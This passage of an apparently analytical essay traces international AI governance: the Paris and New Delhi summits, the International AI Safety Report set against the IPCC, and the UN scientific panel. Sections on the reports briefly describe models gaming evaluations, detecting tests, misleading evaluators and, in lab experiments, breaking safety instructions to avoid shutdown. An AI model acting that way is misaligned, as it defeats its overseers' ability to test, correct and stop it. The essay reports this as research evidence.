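The US government did not give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. The main public evidence of them is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on the summit's second day. In *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs. He complained about two EU laws, one on online content and one on personal data, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on its technology companies.

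Most of this has little to do with the Paris statement. The signatories did not commit to regulating anyone, and one of their six priorities was to help innovation thrive. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* pointed out that they wanted much the same as Vance on jobs. Vance also did not reject international rules altogether. He asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. The clearest conflict was over censorship. The signatories promised to keep working on information integrity, while Vance objected to governments policing what he called "so-called misinformation".

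The reasons given in press reports match the text better. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had asked for no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The organisers did not want to discuss existential risk either, and left it out. But the statement's title included "Sustainable" and "Planet", its paragraph on governance mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity, and its signatories supported two new UN bodies. These accounts are second-hand, but what the United States accepted a year later makes them more credible.

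### Why Britain refused

Britain gave its reasons on the day and repeated them in July 2025, when Baroness Twycross, a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal. Twycross (2025) said the government had agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Sustainability itself was evidently not the obstacle, since Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

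Both complaints are accurate. The signatories listed the work of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20 and promised to avoid duplication, but did not say which body would do what. The word "security" does not appear in the statement.

Britain's reasons for refusing are still odd, because the Bletchley Declaration, which it had drafted, also left international work to existing forums and later summits. Vagueness makes a statement less useful, but it also makes it easier to sign, especially for a government that agrees with most of it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

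The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain did not want to take a different position from Washington. Before the summit, Bradley told Transformer that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with US partners. Downing Street denied any such motive. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." No public evidence settles the question, and both motives may have played a part.

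After the refusals, France played down the importance of the final declaration, according to *AI summit in Paris*, a report by the German technology site Heise. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on bodies such as the planned UN panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued instead that governments should deal with the most advanced models through a separate channel, because putting Bletchley's goals back into a broad summit would produce watered-down texts. He thought the Trump administration might find a separate channel easier to accept, since it would place no burden on the rest of the economy.

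### The New Delhi declaration

India held the next summit in February 2026 and made it broader still. According to Bhatt's *From Safety to Impact* (2026), it was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, and the hosts organised it around the spread of AI, its adoption and its use in development. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says India opened the summit to 300,000 people and calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". A later Brookings commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026), puts the number of participants at 600,000 and reports criticism that companies had captured the summit while civil society was kept out.

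The declaration came out a day late. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the Friday that it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. The delay was probably to collect more signatures, because the wording had hardly changed from a draft of 10 February, available as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

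The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The number had reached 91 by 24 February, according to Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, Britain, China, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed the declaration. So did Russia, which had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Paris statement.

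India had arranged the summit under seven headings, and the declaration has a short passage on each. Most passages refer to something new, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses called the Global AI Impact Commons, a network of scientific institutions, or principles for retraining workers. The signatories "take note" of seven items and "recognize" others, but they did not adopt any of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and "non-binding" three times.

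The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The signatories come closest in a passage on "secure and trusted AI", where they call it important to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, which countries may adapt as they like.

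### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

The US position on international institutions had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that governance had to be local, complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He also warned against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or gave up national self-determination (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

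Yet the United States endorsed the declaration. A comparison of the two texts helps to explain why.

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Signatories reaffirm their commitment to start a UN panel and dialogue | No mention |
| Environment | AI should be "sustainable for people and the planet" | AI should be energy-efficient; the principles are voluntary |
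| Equality and rights | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | No mention of these; AI should benefit "all sections of society" |
| Misinformation | Signatories will keep addressing risks to information integrity | No mention |
| National control | Existing international frameworks guide policy | Respect for "national sovereignty" and national laws |
| New initiatives | Nine countries launch a platform | Signatories take note of voluntary initiatives |

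The New Delhi declaration omitted or greatly softened nearly everything the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It closely fits Brookings's suggestion that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

The United States also stood to gain from a declaration calling for the wide adoption of AI, because its government wanted to sell AI. In his speech, Kratsios announced financing, technical volunteers and other help for countries that buy American chips, models and cloud services. The declaration also suited India and many poorer countries that feared being left out.

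Britain's acceptance of the New Delhi text is harder to explain. On national security, the text offers only a general reference to security in AI systems. It proposes no global governance, which hardly meets Britain's request for more practical clarity on the subject. Under the test it applied in 2025, Britain had at least as much reason to refuse again. Britain probably accepted the text because it contained no obligations and the Americans had already accepted it.

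The declaration won wide agreement but did not mention the new UN bodies. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticised this omission, arguing that it increased the danger that separate initiatives would develop in isolation. It also praised India for moving the discussion beyond a handful of elite capitals. The United States might well have refused to endorse a declaration that committed to the UN bodies.

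Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). He said the most important thing was that there were any at all, and he wanted countries to build binding legal commitments on them.

### What a signature shows

The number of endorsements rose from 29 at Bletchley to 60 in Paris and 91 for New Delhi, counting the EU and other organisations. This rise is weak evidence of growing agreement, because the later hosts also invited many more countries and asked them to agree to different things. At Bletchley, governments had to acknowledge publicly that AI might cause catastrophic harm. In Paris, they had to accept a set of political priorities and support two new UN bodies. In New Delhi, they had to accept that AI's benefits should be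 shared and take note of several voluntary projects.

A signature on the New Delhi text shows very little about a government's policy on AI. The United States could sign it and denounce global governance at the same summit without contradicting itself. China signed all three texts, and its Bletchley signature is the most informative because that text included a claim about AI's dangers that a government might have wanted to avoid.

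Refusals can reveal more than signatures, since they attract criticism and embarrass the host. The American refusal in Paris pointed to real objections, which the New Delhi text avoided. But neither refusal is a good measure of how seriously the country took frontier risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was disappointed by Paris, thought that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on the main security problems, much of it in their government institutes. Most of the signatories had no means of testing a frontier model, and the statement did not require them to acquire any.

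### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the programme and win support for possible initiatives. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preparatory events.

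The plan brings back the word "safe", which was missing from the New Delhi declaration, but contains no commitment to take up the Seoul thresholds again. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, had initially hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights as well, but neither is among the two priorities announced in August 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, has asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. Such a process would answer one of the complaints about New Delhi.

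Swiss officials describe the meeting as a summit on AI governance. If they want the United States to endorse another text, they will have to decide how much that text should say about governance. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

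## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) began at the Bletchley summit and continued through all the later summits, though their subject changed from year to year. The Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It is modeled on the IPCC, but the two differ in who controls the final text.

### How the IPCC produces a report

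Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its first report came out in 1990 and its sixth was complete in 2023, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023). A new report usually takes five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), but the sixth was completed nine years after the fifth. The seventh cycle began in July 2023.

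The IPCC has 195 member governments, whose representatives take the main decisions in plenary meetings (IPCC 2024). For each report, experts draft an outline, and the governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chooses among them, trying to balance disciplines, regions and levels of experience. The authors, who are volunteers, give priority to peer-reviewed research but may also use reports from governments and industry, and they attach standard phrases to their main findings to indicate how certain they are (IPCC, *Preparing Reports*).

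Several rounds of review follow. Any expert with relevant knowledge can comment on the first draft. Experts and governments both review the second draft, which comes with an early version of the summary for policymakers, and governments comment again on the final draft of that summary. The authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments for its sixth assessment.

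Finally, the governments meet to approve the summary line by line. The scientists who drafted it take part to make sure that any change still agrees with the full report. Because the delegates must reach consensus on each sentence, one country can delay approval over a single word, and oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed references to fossil fuels. The full report gets a lighter form of endorsement, called acceptance, which means that governments consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but do not debate each line.

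The IPCC (2024) treats governments' endorsement as the basis of a report's authority. A government that has approved a sentence about the climate will find it awkward to dispute it in a later negotiation.

### How Bengio's team writes the Report

In February 2024 the UK government set out the rules for the first report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments do not negotiate the Report's outline or approve its summary in plenary.

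Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one member, as can the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the OECD. Under the 2024 rules, the panel was to meet at least twice during the writing of each report and comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat would try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they failed, the chair would decide, and members who disagreed could have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

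Many of the nominees are officials. The July 2025 list, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes France's national coordinator for AI and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. It also includes university professors and Japan's nominee, the chief technology officer of Sony. Governments can therefore raise objections directly with the writers, but they have no veto.

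For the second edition, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a team of more than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and non-profit groups. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then read a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers and reviewers from companies and civil society, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The IPCC publishes an answer to every review comment, but the 2024 rules don't require this, so outsiders cannot easily find out which objections the writers rejected. The rules also allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals.

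Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, provides the secretariat. Its staff convene the panel, collect comments, coordinate edits and advise the chair on making the text useful to policymakers. The second edition lists nine people from the British institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. The British state owns the copyright. Bengio wrote in 2024 that Britain had agreed to give the writers complete independence.

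The Report takes much less time to produce than an IPCC report. Its first text was ready six months after Bletchley, whereas the IPCC needs years to take a report from outline to approval. But every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so any of them can praise the Report and still disown its contents.

### The editions from 2024 to 2026

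The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The 75 experts who contributed covered only general-purpose AI and concentrated on its risks. They did not try to assess all its benefits. They said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and what to do about it.

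Britain had planned the full version for the end of 2024. It appeared on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, as Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It ran to nearly 300 pages and had 96 contributors. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* predicted that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety".

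By autumn the report was out of date in several places. In the first of two shorter papers, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio explained that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication and that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. That paper, published in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

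The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and is limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Partly to avoid overlap with the UN's new scientific panel, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. It also adds forecasts, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030.

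In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still cited the February edition. By then Bengio had also become co-chair of the UN Panel, which had published its own preliminary report in July, as described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### How the findings changed

On several subjects, the writers moved from describing possible future risks in 2024 to describing evidence in 2026.

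| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | A risk that could emerge; researchers debate how likely it is | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI in their operations |
| Biological weapons | A risk that could emerge; researchers debate how likely it is | Several developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
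| Programming | Some models can write short programs | AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour |
| Loss of control | A risk that could emerge; researchers debate how likely it is | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
| Future progress | Experts expect anything from a slowdown to extremely rapid progress | A plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible |

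The report's judgement on hacking changed most clearly. By 2026 there were reports of real attacks, and the International AI Safety Report cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It could not establish whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such tools.

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker than it may first appear, because a company that cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a weapon has not shown that the novice would succeed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that it was still difficult to judge how much material obstacles were holding people back. The companies' decisions were still important, because the firms knew the models best and thought the danger credible enough to justify extra precautions in products they wanted to sell.

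The International AI Safety Report found that the programming tasks agents could reliably complete had grown in a year from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. It projected that by 2030, if progress kept to its recent pace, AI would be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the forecast already looks slow, a problem that even a careful yearly report on AI has to contend with.

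The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not yet put themselves beyond human control. But it also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release. This was a new reason to distrust some of the test results, although more were available than in 2024.

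The range of views about future progress hardly narrowed. Reporting this is honest, but it leaves governments with what the second edition calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The Report helps where evidence has arrived, as it has for hacking. It helps less with decisions that depend on how capable AI will be in three years, which was among the things Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had wanted a panel to tell lawmakers.

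### Which governments backed each edition

A government backs the Report by nominating a member of its advisory panel. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, did so for the interim report and the first full edition. For the second edition the number was 29, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only because it includes the EU, the UN and the OECD.

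The missing country was the United States. The other 29 were the same as before.

The United States withdrew late. A Commerce Department official sat on the panel in 2024 under President Biden, and another was still listed in July 2025, six months into President Trump's second term. The Second Key Update, in November 2025, still put the number of countries at 30. Bengio later said the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version.

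The US government gave no public reason. It may have objected to something in the text, but it was also leaving many international bodies at the time. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* counts 66 organisations, including the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that, for UN bodies, leaving means the United States stops taking part or stops paying. The administration had just left the IPCC, so it was unlikely to endorse a report modelled on the IPCC's work, whatever the draft contained.

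The absence of a US nominee from the panel had little practical effect, because researchers at American universities still wrote parts of the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all supplied reviewers. It mattered more politically. In January 2025 Britain could present the Report as a common account that both the American and Chinese governments had supported. A year later China still had a nominee on the panel, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not.

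### The Report against the IPAIS principles

Global engagement was the first of the seven principles that Suleyman and colleagues set for IPAIS. The Report has made a good start, with nominees from every inhabited continent, but its membership is based on the guest list of a British summit. About 165 IPCC member countries have no nominee, and the American withdrawal has weakened the Report's claim to represent the main AI powers.

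The Report does better on the principle that scientists should lead the work. The writers have full discretion under the chair, and the panel gives only technical feedback. It also keeps to the principle of staying out of politics, since it has no regulatory powers and makes no recommendations, but it still lost a government's support.

The first edition covered much more than safety and security, the planned focus of IPAIS. The second came much closer to that focus by dropping copyright, privacy and the environment, although it still has chapters on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

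The Report falls short on benchmarks, which IPAIS was to help develop. It mostly summarises tests that others have run, and the closest it comes to new measures is the forecasts and scenarios in its second edition. Better tests would be valuable because the Report describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. The national safety institutes have taken on the work of building these tests.

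The gap is widest on access to companies' private information. The Report has no more power to demand it than IPAIS would have had. Its stated method is to synthesise existing research, and the second edition says that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Eighteen companies reviewed a draft, but a company can correct what outsiders have written about it without revealing anything new. None of the eighteen was a Chinese developer.

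Two of the second edition's most prominent findings rest on what companies chose to disclose. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, and the evidence on biological weapons depends partly on developers' accounts of their pre-release tests. If a company had found something equally worrying and not disclosed it, Bengio's team would probably not have known.

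The IPAIS proposal tied its last principle, independence, to stable funding. When Britain published the first full edition of the Report, it promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" and confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025. A year later the secretariat was still in the British institute. Officials had said that the UN's Global Digital Compact and the network of safety institutes would inform the choice of a home, but neither had taken over the Report.

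Rishi Sunak's Conservative government commissioned the Report, and the Labour government that replaced it in July 2024 continued to support it. There is no public sign that Britain has used its position to change a finding. But Britain could end the Report in its present form by reassigning nine civil servants, and the writers have no endowment or treaty to rely on.

### The objection to an IPCC for AI

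Some critics opposed having a panel at all. Norman Lewis, a visiting fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, published *AI hysteria is out of control* in October 2023, a week after Suleyman and Schmidt's article. He argued that the experts who would sit on such a panel were the main source of exaggerated claims about AI, and cited Ian Hogarth, the head of Britain's AI taskforce, who had written of "God-like AI" that might destroy the human race. Lewis thought a panel would give such opinions the standing of settled science. He also thought it would move decisions out of public debate and into government agencies and large technology companies, which could use alarm about safety to obtain licensing rules that kept out competitors.

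Lewis thought the IPCC had done the same for climate policy and called it a "debate-ender". This describes the IPCC poorly, since its authors have to report how certain each finding is and where the literature supports more than one view. He also wrote that IPAIS would regulate AI, which it was expressly meant not to do.

But his point about AI was reasonable, because climate scientists in 1990 could draw on long records of measurements, while AI researchers in 2023 were arguing about systems that did not yet exist. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, has dismissed the idea. An official who reads a report bearing the flags of 30 countries may not notice that a passage rests on informed guesswork.

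The usual reply is that a panel can report disagreement as well as consensus. The British rules require this, and the interim report has a separate section for differing views. The contributors are also more varied than Lewis feared, and include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for doubting predictions of imminent superintelligence. The second edition concludes that current systems cannot yet escape human control, which suggests that its contributors were not trying to frighten governments. Without the Report, ministers would still take expert advice on AI, but it would be more likely to come from whichever expert or company reached them first.

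The chair's influence remains a problem. The chair has the final say on the Report and has strong public views on its subject. A chair who agreed with LeCun might have appointed different writers and given loss of control much less space. At the IPCC, an elected bureau chooses the authors and nearly 200 governments argue over the summary, so no individual's opinions matter much. Britain could reduce this risk without slowing the work much by publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' answers, as the IPCC does.

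*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a second criticism, about what the report counts as safety. The paper welcomes the first edition's account of how hard it is to measure AI capabilities but objects that the remedies it proposes are mostly technical. The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. On this view, a reliable model is not necessarily safe. A hospital could harm patients with a model that performs exactly as designed if staff have no time to check its output or no authority to overrule it.

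The second edition partly meets this criticism. It discusses commercial pressure on developers and the weakness of public institutions, and it devotes a section to helping societies withstand and recover from AI failures. But it drops bias and privacy, two subjects in which harm often depends on how an organisation uses a model.

### Whether governments used it

Several governments have circulated the Report. In January 2025 the UK government sent an advance copy of the first edition to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, calling it an important future resource for policymakers. The Australian Department of Industry made the November paper available to Australian readers in its *Second key update* (2025), and later did the same with the second edition. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

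It is much harder to find a decision that a government made because of the Report. The writers timed each full edition for a summit, and the outcomes of those summits are some evidence that the Report had little influence. Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, praised the first edition and said that the work must continue in the long term. Two weeks later, the Paris statement left out nearly all the risks that edition covered. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, drew attention to model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in his foreword to the second edition. The New Delhi declaration, which his government presented later that month, did not mention risk.

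The IPCC's first report had a more visible effect. In 1990 the UN General Assembly took note of its findings and decided to start negotiating a climate convention, which opened for signature in 1992. Nothing comparable has followed the Report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because governments had asked for the climate assessment through the UN, where they could also act on it. Bengio's team delivers its findings to a series of summits, each with a different host and agenda.

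## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting at which governments would hear the panel's findings. The UN Panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva a few days later. Through these meetings, the UN Panel has a regular audience that includes every UN member state, which Bengio's team lacks. Neither the UN Panel nor the Global Dialogue can require companies or governments to do anything, and the United States opposes both.

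### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

In July 2023, António Guterres offered the Security Council three models for a UN entity on AI and left an advisory board to consider the options. He appointed the board, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, that autumn, with just under 40 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*.

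Guterres had said in 2023 that he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the IAEA. His advisers considered an agency but did not recommend creating one, and they set no date for returning to the question. They thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being they proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

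The US government wanted less than this. In the 1 April 2024 draft of the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, governments recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance". According to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, the United States answered the advisers' early proposals with a paper of its own. American reluctance therefore predates President Trump's second term, although his administration has turned it into open opposition.

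Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement on international cooperation. They committed to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). They also decided to set up the panel and start the dialogue, but left the membership, funding and working methods of both to further talks.

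### The terms of resolution 79/325

Those talks took eleven months. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the main dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Both sides wanted to protect it from large technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating rules. Oweke thought they settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency.

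The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States demanded a recorded vote on a different resolution that morning and cast the only vote against it, but did not request one on the AI resolution. It declared its opposition a month later, at a Security Council debate the day before the Global Dialogue's ceremonial launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

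The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is four pages long. Its main terms for the UN Panel are these:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
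- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and, once appointed, for as long as they serve.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
- They synthesise existing research in one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. They can add short briefs on particular subjects.
- The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.
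- The panel and the Global Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

The military exclusion removes the uses of AI over which governments compete most directly. It also affects subjects that are only partly military. The UN Panel's members concluded that their mandate excluded malicious uses of chemical and biological technology to the extent that these uses concerned the military domain.

The Assembly gave the two bodies no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which had to be public. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy interests of its own, to provide this support, and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The digital office does coordinate the secretariat,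 but officials from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and other agencies serve as rapporteurs.

Both bodies could also be short-lived. The Assembly may reconsider their mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The panel's first members serve until February 2029, so governments could change the panel's mandate, or decline to continue it, before those members' terms end.

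### The vote on the members

Guterres's list of 40 names reached the Assembly in February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states have no recorded vote.

The American representative called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection to regulation makes more sense as a warning about what the UN might do next.

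Ukraine supported the panel's purpose but abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39.

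The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. American scientists could join despite the American vote because members serve as individuals. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The resolution allows this because it limits how many members can come from any one employer, but not how many can come from industry as a whole.

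Britain voted for the list, and its representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The request was sensible because the Assembly had not settled the procedures itself.

### The preliminary report

The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released the report on 1 July. It is about 60 pages long, a fifth the length of the first full International AI Safety Report, but covers far more subjects.

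The panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and the panel's members expected that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal) would soon finish work that takes a programmer days or weeks.

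Testing has also become harder. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, recognise when they are being tested and mislead evaluators. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The members wrote that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". They also found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and cited laboratory experiments in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

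Much of the report is about who controls AI and who goes without it. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15 per cent and the rest of the world has 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The members argued that access to AI products does not close the gap if a country cannot adapt, test or influence them. They gave the example of Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

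The members also described harms that had already occurred. They cited an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes, and they linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe. The evidence on jobs was less clear. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay.

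The members also listed questions they could not answer with confidence. These include whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across an economy, how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic, and whether any of the existing rules for AI work. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few came with any measure of their actual effect. This gap is important because the report is for governments choosing between such instruments.

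The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because, they argued, doing so would politicise the evidence. Mila reports that they presented the text as a common baseline for all governments. However, the text does not always avoid policy recommendations. It says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, which is an unspecific policy recommendation. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising option for talks between developers, governments and scientists. A UN body with a UN secretariat should be careful about suggesting that.

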